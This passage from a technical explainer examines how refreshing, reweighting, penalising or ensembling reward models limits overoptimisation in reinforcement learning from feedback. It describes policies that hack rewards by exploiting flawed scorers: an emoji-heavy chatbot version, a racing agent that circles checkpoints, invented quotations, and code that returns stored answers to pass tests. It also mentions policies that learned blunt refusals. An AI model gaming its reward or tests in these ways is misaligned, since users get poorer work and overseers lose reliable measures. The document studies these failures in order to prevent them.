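Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy, but its training had used about 20 per cent more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more policies, each with 52 billion parameters, under identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The second policy's reward model was trained on the same number, split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

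The extra quality can't have come from the amount of data. But only a third of the mixture came from policies trained against a reward model, and another third came from best-of-n sampling, so the result might reflect better responses in general rather than the policy's own responses. The result also comes from a single pair of training runs.

Wolf and colleagues give more detail on the same question. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds, and one with four, and measured gold reward on 2,000 unseen prompts.

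In the first round, all the comparisons came from the initial policy, as they do for a frozen reward model. When the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, its gold reward dropped below zero. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence if every policy restarted from the initial one. This was true whether the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, the latest 1,000, or a fixed-size sample from every round.

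Comparing these three options separates the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data fairly well. A reward model that trains on the latest 1,000 comparisons has no more data in round four than in round one, so its improvement comes from fresher data. The sampled and pooled options both draw on all four rounds, but the pool has 4,000 comparisons. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, so the amount of data matters too. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons.

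The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so it can't show whether collecting more comparisons from that policy would have given the same protection. Ackermann and colleagues' argument about misspecification gives a reason to doubt that it would, but Gao and colleagues found that extra data from the initial policy helped.

The setting also exaggerates the danger of freezing the reward model. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats subtracted 0.02 from the reward. With bounded rewards and β = 0.05, the divergence is limited to 40 nats, well below the level at which the first-round policies collapsed.

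The latest-only reward models also provide some evidence against the worry about relearners. In round four, a reward model trained only on responses from the previous, fully optimised policy still successfully trained a policy that restarted from the initial one. The problem may be less severe for language models than in HalfCheetah because the initial language model already writes competently, whereas a relearner in HalfCheetah starts by moving at random.

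### Why the gains flattened

For most methods, the improvement became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. To find the source of the overoptimisation, Wolf and colleagues compared the overall distributions of learned and gold rewards as each policy trained. The mismatch first shrank as the policy's responses came to resemble those the reward model had trained on, then grew again as the responses moved beyond them. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first.

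We would expect this pattern from covariate shift, because each new reward model is accurate around the previous policy, but the new policy moves away from that region. However, two reward models could give the same distribution of scores while disagreeing about every individual response, so a small mismatch doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate.

Refreshing could stop if retraining the reward model on the responses of a policy optimised against it produced the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a point. One of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a different kind of response the highest-scoring one. In the example with types A and B,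 at a low β, moving type B's learned reward from just below 0.5 to just above it can change nearly everything the policy writes.

### Policies that do not recover

The theory allows each policy to continue from the last one, but when Wolf and colleagues tried this, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same data-sampling method, policies that restarted from the initial policy improved every round.

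Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after prolonged optimisation. A policy that writes almost nothing but overrated responses rarely produces a better one for the new reward model to reinforce. Starting from a policy partway between the old starting policy and the newly trained one gave steady gains on average, but it didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised most severely. This method worked much better with the larger reward model.

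A drawback of restarting is that each policy has only one round of training to relearn everything. Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy in each round.

Ibarz and colleagues saw their Atari agents' scores fall and then recover without a restart as new labels arrived during training. Their reward model was updated repeatedly while the agent was learning, so new labels could correct bad behaviour early, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' setup a policy had 6,000 steps to exploit each reward model before anyone labelled the results. The domains differ too much for the comparison to be a fair test of refresh frequency, but the results fit the theoretical advice to spread a fixed labelling budget over many rounds.

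### How quickly does a reward model go out of date?

Early developers of chat models refreshed their reward models about once a week. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a typical weekly cycle in which crowdworkers talk to the newest model and compare its responses. It also says that the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout, which is a form of pooling.

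*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between releases, annotators compared responses in new conversations, and the team retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the old and new comparisons together. The paper reports results for four batches, which date from late 2024 and are 25 to 41 days apart.

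The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50.

| Newest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model was correct on 72.5 per cent of pairs from its own batch but only 57.2 per cent of October's. Retraining raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1 per cent. On separate comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters, reward models scored 50.3 to 54.6 per cent on the next batch, and 62.8 to 66.9 per cent after retraining on it.

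A reward model can be less accurate on new pairs simply because they are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on all their data ranked 74 per cent of the original pairs correctly, but only 67 per cent of those from refreshed policies, because it is harder to choose between two good responses. This explanation doesn't fit Meta's results well, since the December reward model was about equally accurate on all four batches.

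However, the change in policy is unlikely to be the only cause. Each batch also brought new conversations with different users and characters, and some responses came from other models or from prompting a model to rewrite an existing response. The table therefore measures how quickly a reward model went out of date from all these changes combined.

These results also allow a rough estimate of regret. Over the three refreshes in the table, the reward model misranked an average of 41.7 per cent of pairs in the next batch before it was retrained. The December reward model, applied in hindsight, misranked 25.6 per cent of the same pairs. Regret after three refreshes, measured in misranked pairs, was therefore about 16 percentage points. The bound uses the size of reward errors instead, so these figures can't be used directly in it, but they suggest that regret was still far from negligible.

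A developer who wants to track error in this way also needs good labels. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, and disagreement between the annotators hid a real improvement in the reward model. When one annotator's label was treated as the right answer, further training hardly changed the accuracy of their standard kind of reward model, which started at 59.0 per cent and ended between 58.9 and 60.2. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to about 71 per cent.

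### Failures despite fresh labels

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests. This shows that a system with a refreshed reward model can keep improving by a measure other than the reward model's own score. The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from refreshing, because they had no arm with a frozen reward model and the team was making other improvements at the same time, such as letting characters generate images.

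The exception was version 12. On user conversations, its win rate against the previous version, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7 per cent, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal test conversations, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. Total engagement among people who used the product fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They also noticed a sharp rise in emojis.

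After this, the team aimed for a reward-model win rate of about 60 per cent and treated anything above 65 as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again. One failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold, but it shows that a policy can overoptimise within a single round even if developers retrain the reward model about once a month. It also shows why it is useful to check the policy against a second set of conversations, since the problem was visible there before release.

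Other failures match the conditions under which the linear bound no longer holds. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress, even with a refreshed reward model, because they never reached behaviour worth rewarding. Expert demonstrations fixed this in Montezuma's Revenge, but Private Eye also needed automatic labels that ranked the expert's play above the agent's. Both games are hard to explore even for agents trained on the true score, so the reward model isn't the only cause.

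Bai and colleagues had a similar gap in their data on harmful requests. To explore what could go wrong, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but very little about what an excellent response looks like. The policy learned to refuse bluntly instead of explaining what was wrong with the request. More comparisons of the same kind would not have closed the gap, so they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead.

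Labels can also be consistently wrong. When people labelled Atari clips in place of a program, they sometimes preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction but had earned no points. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. Human labels produced clearly lower scores than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The reward model was trained on fresh labels throughout, but those labels kept favouring the wrong behaviour.

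### Correcting a reward function instead of relearning it

Retraining can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Suppose a racing agent learns that circling through the same checkpoints earns more than finishing the race, and a person says that finishing is better. The reward model can fit this judgement by lowering the score for circling or by raising the score for finishing. If it raises the score for finishing, it may also overrate other behaviour that shares some of the same moves as finishing, and the next policy may exploit that error.

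Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method that favours lowering the score. It starts with a reward function that a person has written by hand, and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the current policy and a reference policy both attempt the task, and a labeller compares their attempts. The method then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far, with two extra costs:

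- When the original reward function already ranked a pair correctly, any correction to either attempt adds to the training loss.
- When it ranked a pair wrongly, only corrections to the preferred attempt add to the loss, so the cheapest fix is to lower the score of the other one.

Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so the method can still raise scores if the original reward function was too pessimistic. Comparing the current policy with a reference policy also avoids pairs in which both attempts have the same flaw.

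On a set of tasks designed to show reward hacking, the uncorrected hand-written reward functions produced very poor policies. The repaired ones produced policies that matched or beat those from every competing method, including learning a reward model from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The labels were simulated and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiments don't test how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes. The method also needs a starting reward function that is mostly right, and such a function is easier to write for controlling traffic than for judging prose.

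### Does the loss grow in proportion to task length?

The bound for refreshed reward models is linear in the length of the task, but none of these experiments varies only the length. Wolf and colleagues, for example, capped every response at 256 tokens. McKinney and colleagues varied the amount of training between rounds of labelling, not the length of the task.

Ibarz and colleagues fixed the policy and the reward model after training, then compared learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, a reward model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its totals over 1,000 steps tracked the true score well. Hero showed a similar pattern. One would expect this if many of the errors cancel out, leaving the total error below the T · ε_π limit.

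However, that limit holds for any fixed policy, whether the reward model is frozen or refreshed. It is harder to tell whether the error per step stays small as policies learn to carry out longer tasks.

In conversations, a policy can face a shift in the states it trains on even when the reward model is refreshed. Nie and colleagues trained their policy on one response at a time, using past conversations, so it learned to continue histories that an earlier version had helped to write. In a randomised test, they compared two policies trained from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The first produced 10.6 per cent more engagement among active users.

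One could test the linear bound directly by training policies on versions of one task with, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, and measuring how much less total reward each policy earns than a good comparison policy. Each step would need its own reward, because a single pass-or-fail score caps this loss at 1 however long the task is. Between 50 and 400 steps, the loss would grow 8-fold if growth is linear and 64-fold if it is quadratic.

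The experiment would also have to measure the reward model's error per step on each policy's own samples. If that error doubled between the shortest and longest tasks, the loss could grow sixteenfold without contradicting the bound. A second set of policies, trained against frozen reward models with the same number of labels, would show whether refreshing keeps the error per step from rising.

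## Can the shift be limited without new labels?

Refreshing the reward model removes the learned policy's density ratio from the error bound, but people have to compare new responses in every round. Without new comparisons, a developer can restrict the policy, use the old comparisons differently, or distrust high scores on unfamiliar responses. For some tasks, the developer can also replace the reward model with a program.

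### Staying close to the data

As the example with type G showed, a strong KL penalty limits how much the policy can favor good responses, even if the reward model is perfect. With a weak penalty such as β = 0.05, density ratios can reach e^(1/β), or about 485 million, for rewards between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues add a second penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over π_ref's responses, which equals (coverage coefficient − 1)/2. Suppose a policy always writes one response that π_ref writes once in a thousand times. Its KL divergence is 6.9 nats, so at β = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.35. Its χ² divergence is about 500, so the χ² penalty is 25. With the χ² term, the largest density ratio is about 1 + 1/β, or 21.

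The table shows how often the optimal policy produces a type of response whose learned reward is 0.5 higher than that of all other responses. Each penalty is applied separately, with β = 0.05.

| Share under π_ref | Share with a KL penalty | Share with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% | 0.1% |

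The χ² penalty lets the policy switch completely to responses that appear often in the comparisons, but it can make rare ones at most about 11 times as common. Type B, the overrated type, is only 1 in 1,000 responses, so the true reward stays at about 0.49 instead of falling to 0.02. However, the penalty limits rare responses whether or not they deserve their scores. If the rare type were type G and the reward model scored it correctly, the χ² penalty would hold the true reward at about 0.51, while the KL penalty would let it reach 0.98.

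The theoretical advantage comes from the three-way split of the loss. Let s be the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on π_ref's responses, and let C(π) now be the coverage coefficient. The average reward error on any policy's samples is then at most s√C(π). The χ² penalty subtracts (β/2) · C(π), apart from a constant. For the learned policy, the possible overrating minus the penalty is s√C(π̂) − (β/2) · C(π̂), which can't exceed s²/(2β) whatever the policy writes. Therefore

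V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ s√C(π_c) + (β/2) · C(π_c) + s²/(2β).

The only coverage term left is the comparator's, as in the bound for a refreshed reward model. With type B, s² is 0.001, so the last term is 0.01 at β = 0.05.

The drawback is the middle term, which can be very large for long responses. In the earlier example with 200 two-way word choices, a comparator policy that picks the favoured word 60 per cent of the time has a coverage coefficient of 2,550. At β = 0.05, the middle term is then about 64. A much smaller β would reduce it but increase the last term. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

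A variant of DPO applies the χ² term by adding the density ratio to its logarithm in the training loss. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge, the variant won 56.5 per cent of its comparisons at β = 0.05 after one pass over the data. DPO won 55.8 per cent, a difference well within the error. After four passes, the variant won 48.0 per cent and DPO 38.0. At β = 0.005, also after four passes, the variant won 51.6 per cent and DPO 0.5. The χ² term therefore greatly reduced the harm from bad settings but hardly improved the best result. Both methods trained on fixed responses, so this is only indirect evidence about on-policy reinforcement learning.

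Small changes in an agent's action probabilities can lead it to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalises changes in which states and actions the agent visits. In every environment tested, this gave higher true reward than penalising changes in action probabilities. In some environments, it was hard to tune the penalty on action probabilities to prevent reward hacking while still allowing improvement. The χ² version of the penalty on states and actions was also less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version.

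### Reweighting the old comparisons

A penalty leaves the reward model unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain it on the same comparisons, weighted differently. They argued that the best reward model for π_ref's responses is not the best one for a later policy's responses.

The probability of a particular comparison is the product of four probabilities: that the prompt comes up, that the policy writes the first response, that it writes the second, and that people choose the one they chose. When the policy changes from π_ref to π, only the two writing probabilities change. The ratio of new to old probability is therefore

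w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x)].

This is called an importance weight. Multiplying the loss on each old comparison by w gives, on average, the loss that the reward model would have on pairs from the current policy. In the summary example, π_ref occasionally writes two 30-word summaries of the same post. As the policy moves towards that length, those few comparisons get most of the weight, and the fitted rate changes from 0.2 points per word to about −0.2.

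Weighting the comparisons adds statistical noise. The effective number of comparisons is roughly the actual number divided by the square of the coverage coefficient, because each weight contains two density ratios. With 278,000 comparisons, a coefficient of 1.65 leaves about 102,000 effective comparisons, while a coefficient of 2,550 leaves far fewer than one. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the weights only add noise.

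Ackermann and colleagues applied the full weights in their task with two-dimensional actions. They retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds instead of stagnating.

They then tested the method on language models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and judged the results. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the average win rate against reference summaries over three seeds rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 per cent with two retrainings. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with a related algorithm, it rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. On a chatbot task the gains were only about 3 or 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and the judging instead of the gold model,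 the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

These gains are substantial, but it is doubtful that much of them comes from the weights, because retraining with these weights is very close to retraining without any. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also compared the new policy with a mixture containing 10 per cent of it, which caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent is applied. The largest possible weight was therefore 1.0023, and a pair with a true weight of e^(−100) still counted about 90 per cent as much as a pair with a weight of 1.

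The method also changes two other things. It resets the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and it measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from π_ref. An ablation with one seed separated these changes:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
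| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

The new KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, although it doesn't correct the reward model. Retraining and weighting together account for the other 4.2. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a version that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes. Retraining alone might help, because a new training run produces some different random errors, and the policy no longer benefits from having exploited the old ones.

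Varying the exponent doesn't clearly show whether importance weighting itself helps. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent. The win rate should rise at first if stronger weighting helped steadily, and fall if it only added noise, but this pattern looks more like variation between runs. Ordinary PPO scored 64.4 per cent in this comparison, nearly 5 points more than in the ablation. The experiment on the plane is therefore better evidence for importance weighting than the language results, which support the method as a whole.

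The package is cheap, at least. Two retrainings increased total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

### Learning from unlabelled samples

Importance weighting can't use the current policy's own responses, because nobody has compared them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL that uses such responses without labels. The reward model is a language model with two output layers:

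- The reward head learns from the old comparisons in the usual way.
- The critic head tries to tell the old responses from the new ones, using the language model's internal features.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the features of old and new responses, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training the language model to reduce this estimate makes the two sets of features more similar. If the features become indistinguishable, a rule that the reward head learned on the old responses should also work on the new ones.

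Wu and Choudhury tested this during reinforcement learning on questions that sound harmful but may not be, such as how to kill a Python process. A 2-billion-parameter policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to those samples. Averaged over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model. The training set had only 227 prompts, and the true reward depended only on the choice to comply or refuse, so the test is much simpler than judging an essay.

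Unlabelled responses show what the policy now writes, but not whether people like it. Suppose the old comparisons contain genuine quotations, which people preferred, and the policy begins inventing quotations. Making the two kinds of response look alike to the reward model removes the information it needs to tell them apart. Matching the two distributions can also mislead the reward model if the proportion of good responses has changed. Half of the responses in the old comparisons won, so if everything the policy now writes is bad, matching makes some of these bad responses resemble winners.

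Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the features can align incorrectly. In their example, a reward model learns to find the odd one out in a list of fruit containing one vegetable, and is then given a list of vegetables containing one fruit. The model can match fruit with vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer every time.

The paper bounds the error on new responses by the error on old ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, where K is the most the learned reward can change per unit of distance. The proof needs an extra assumption about the true reward, as the summary example shows. Suppose people compared 10-word summaries with 29-word ones and preferred the longer. The policy now writes summaries of 12 and 31 words, each only two words longer than before, but people would prefer the shorter. If the learned reward rises by 0.2 points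 per word, the bound limits the new error to about 0.22, but the actual error, on the paper's own measure, is 0.98. A valid bound would have to compare the new preferred summaries with the old preferred ones, and likewise for the rejected ones, which requires labels for the new pairs.

Transfer was also weakest where the change was largest. A reward model trained on short fragments of student essays had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores of full essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, but training on labelled full essays gave 0.86.

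A developer can also infer the missing labels from the policy's own responses. Ackermann and colleagues tried a method that samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as better than the others. With the 1-billion-parameter policy, the method's win rate averaged 57.1 per cent, below the 62.9 per cent for ordinary PPO, though it varied widely between seeds. A policy's most common response is weak evidence of quality when the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

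### Pessimism and ensembles

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-n sampling, the last two methods, which are pessimistic, showed no overoptimisation, while averaging still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

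Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in their later training. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but some forms of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles because every member made similar errors.

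To see why, write the score from reward model i as

r̂ᵢ = true reward + shared error + own errorᵢ.

Subtracting one reward model's score from another's cancels any error they share, so disagreement measures only the errors specific to each model. In the example with type B, suppose that each of five reward models independently has a 20 per cent chance of overrating it. The chance that all five do so is about 1 in 3,000, so taking the lowest score will nearly always catch the mistake. But if they all overrate type B because the comparisons contain no evidence against it, each gives it a score of 1. The lowest score is then 1, the disagreement is zero, and the policy learns exactly what it would from a single reward model. Five models that can only assign a fixed number of points per word will likewise all give a 40-word summary a high score.

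Pessimism also has a drawback when the scores are right on average. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. If the models disagree more about a good but unfamiliar response than about a familiar one, taking the lowest score therefore penalizes the unfamiliar response more.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers and reports about the same gold reward as with three separate models. However, members that share a network make more of the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), which combines several expert networks in one reward model, cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of adapted weights resisted reward hacking better than members with separate output layers.

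A developer can also be pessimistic without training several models. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible reward function that has a correlation of r with the learned reward on the reference policy's samples. They then train the policy to do well under the worst of them. This covers errors that an ensemble's members would all share. If the true reward is in that set, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

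r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(C − 1 − g²).

Here g is the rise in learned reward, C is the coverage coefficient, and the result is in standard deviations of true reward under the reference policy. The expression under the second root is the part of the policy's shift that the learned reward doesn't account for, and in the worst case this part lowers true reward. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 if C is 2 and 0.2 if C is 3. If C is 6, the bound is −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy.

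Suppose type A responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the reward model scores them correctly, while still overrating type B. The correlation would then be about 0.99. The penalty for moving towards type B would be about twice the gain in learned reward, so the policy would avoid doing so even if all ensemble members agreed. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than the χ² penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. However, someone has to supply r, which can't be read directly from the old comparisons. If all type A responses were equally good, as in the original example, the correlation would be −1 despite a training error of only one in a thousand, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

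### Replacing the reward model with a program

For some tasks, a developer can score the policy's outputs with a program, such as a set of tests for code. This scorer has no training distribution, so it avoids the distribution shift of a learned reward model. The outputs it scores still shift as the policy trains, and the density-ratio bound applies to any scoring rule, learned or not. Even if only one in a thousand of π_ref's programs passes the tests without working, reinforcement learning could make such programs common, as it did with invented quotations.

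Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired hand-written reward functions that had also produced poor policies, even though no reward model was scoring behaviour unlike its training data. Remedies that keep a policy near familiar behaviour can still help in such cases, because they don't depend on whether the reward is learned or hand-written.

A flaw in a program that assigns rewards is usually easier to repair than one in a reward model. Once a developer notices that the policy returns stored answers for the ten inputs in a test, they can generate new inputs at random and rescore every earlier attempt without asking anyone for a judgement. But they have to notice the flaw first, and they have no reason to look for it when the policy passes every test.
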